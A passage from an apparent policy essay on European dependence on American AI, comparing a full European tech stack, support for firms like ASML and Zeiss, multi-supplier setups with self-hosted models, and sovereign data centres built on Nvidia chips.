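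The strongest objection to a full European stack concerns chips. A European factory for AI processors would use machines from ASML, but also from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The foreign direct product rule would therefore let Washington restrict the factory's output, as it does with TSMC's. Europe would have to replace the American machines too to be free of American export controls. The case for a full stack is much stronger for software and cloud services, where Europe already has working products.

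*Strengthening Europe's indispensable parts* costs far less because it builds on already successful companies. In 2024, for example, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven to persuade ASML to keep growing there. The same approach could support Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, or Siemens' chip-design software. European companies would keep access to the best American AI in the meantime.

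This strategy relies on the United States needing Europe too much to cut it off. That might deter a general shutdown, but it did not protect the Dutch users of Anthropic's models in June or the court in The Hague. No government will stop exporting lithography machines over one prosecutor's email account. The leverage also belongs mainly to the Netherlands and Germany. If Portugal or Greece were cut off, it would have to trust those two countries to use their leverage on its behalf, at some cost to Dutch and German companies.

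An organisation that uses *several suppliers* accepts that any one of them may fail. It might use Claude for most work, keep Mistral Large 4 or a Chinese model on its own server, and write its software so that it can switch between them. This would have limited the damage from the shutdown in June. Running a model on its own server also means that an American warrant served on a cloud provider can't reach the data the organisation gives that model.

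The main objection to this strategy is that Europe would depend on developers' willingness to publish good models. Alibaba already keeps its flagship closed, and Mistral needs income too. A second supplier also has to be ready before the first one fails, because a hospital that has never run its software on the backup model would discover any problems only after the cut-off.

Europe can combine the three. The third takes very little money from the others and addresses the kind of cut-off that has actually happened, so it makes sense to do it first. European-owned clouds for courts, ministries and the police come next, since these institutions are most exposed to sanctions and disclosure orders. Spending tens of billions on a European rival to TSMC is much harder to justify while its factory would still need American machines.

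### Does a sovereign data centre full of American chips make sense?

Critics of the gigafactories argue that buying Nvidia's processors only moves the dependence from the cloud provider to the chip supplier. They are right that dependence remains, because Washington could refuse the next delivery and the owner would still need Nvidia's software updates and spare parts. American law, including the November rule on renting chips to Chinese-owned companies, also continues to apply to the processors once they are in Europe.

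But the new dependence is less dangerous than the old one, because chips that Europe already owns would keep working. A government would have time to negotiate, look for other suppliers or ration computing power. American authorities would also find it harder to make a European operator hand over data.

The EU could use the gigafactories to reduce the remaining dependence a little. If the gigafactories spent 5% of their computing budget on European chips for running finished models, the orders would be worth about $1 billion. By comparison, VSORA raised $46 million in 2025 to bring its first AI chip to market. The cloud act would encourage such purchases without requiring them, and private investors will probably prefer Nvidia's chips unless someone else covers the risk.
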